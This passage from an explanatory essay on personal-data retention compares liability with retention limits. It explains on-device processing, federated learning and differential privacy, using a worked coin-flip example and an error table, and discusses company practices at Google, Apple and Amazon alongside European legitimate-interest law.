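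Liability could replace a retention limit where the company has the money to pay and victims can trace the harm to it. Only holding less data helps when a government lawfully demands the data, since the company has done nothing wrong, or when a fraud combines data from several leaks, since victims can't trace the harm to one company.

### Learning from data without keeping it

Some engineers would avoid the choice by learning what they need from personal data without taking the data itself. The PCAST advisers wanted the government to encourage tools that do this. *Privacy Is Power*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), introduces a *Foreign Affairs* article in which CSET researchers argue for such tools. Three techniques matter most, and companies often combine them.

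*On-device processing* means that a phone or speaker processes data itself and sends the company little or nothing. Dana's speaker could recognize "turn on the lights" without uploading any audio. However, small devices run small models, which make more mistakes on difficult requests.

In *federated learning*, each device improves a copy of a shared model with its own data and sends back only the changes, which a server averages. Accuracy can suffer when people's data differ a lot, but Google's *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (2018) reported that a keyboard trained this way guessed the next word about as well as one trained on a server. The changes can leak information, and researchers have reconstructed training images from them.

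*Differential privacy* adds random noise so that no result depends much on any one person. If two datasets differ only in one person's data, the probability of any result may differ between them by at most a fixed factor, usually written *e*^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

A simple version uses coins. Suppose a company wants to know how many users have a certain illness. Each phone secretly flips a coin and reports the truth on heads. On tails it flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the illness reports "yes" three quarters of the time and someone without it a quarter of the time, so the factor is 3 and no single answer proves whether a user is ill. If 10% of users are ill, about 30% of phones will report "yes". The company subtracts 25 points and doubles the rest to recover the 10%.

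| Users asked | Typical error with true answers | Typical error with coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 points | 9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 points | 0.09 points |

If noise is added to each person's answer before the company collects it, the company needs about nine times as many people to get the same precision as it would from true answers. A very large company has enough people for that, but a small one can no longer detect anything rare. If the company instead collects the true answers and adds noise only to the total, the noise typically shifts the count by about one person, but the company then holds everyone's true answers.

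Differential privacy reduces accuracy much more in training a large model than in counting. When Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained this way, in 2025, it reported that the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. In return, the model is very unlikely to repeat any one passage from its training text, a protection that a retention limit can't offer.

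Companies have adopted these techniques without a law naming them. Google used a form of differential privacy to collect statistics from its Chrome browser in 2014, and Apple followed on iPhones in 2016. But companies mostly use them for particular features and keep their ordinary archives. Google trains its keyboard's language models on people's phones but still stores Gemini chats for 18 months by default.

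Companies can also withdraw privacy options they have offered. In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that let some Echo speakers process audio on the device and send Amazon only text, explaining that its generative AI features needed the computing power of its cloud. Owners could still ask Amazon not to save the recordings, but the audio now went to Amazon's cloud. Hahn and Alva hope that AI will make privacy and profit compatible in a way that online advertising never did, and they want companies to deliberately build limits into AI systems, for example by restricting which databases an AI agent can open. Amazon's decision suggests that AI can also give companies a reason to weaken privacy protections.

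The PCAST advisers opposed limits on retention but thought technical measures worked best when backed by laws with civil or criminal penalties. European law already encourages companies to use such measures. A company that relies on legitimate interest must show that no less intrusive method would work just as effectively, so each privacy technique that works as well as ordinary training makes a stored archive harder to justify. A company can still argue that it needs the archive if the private version of its model is slightly less accurate.
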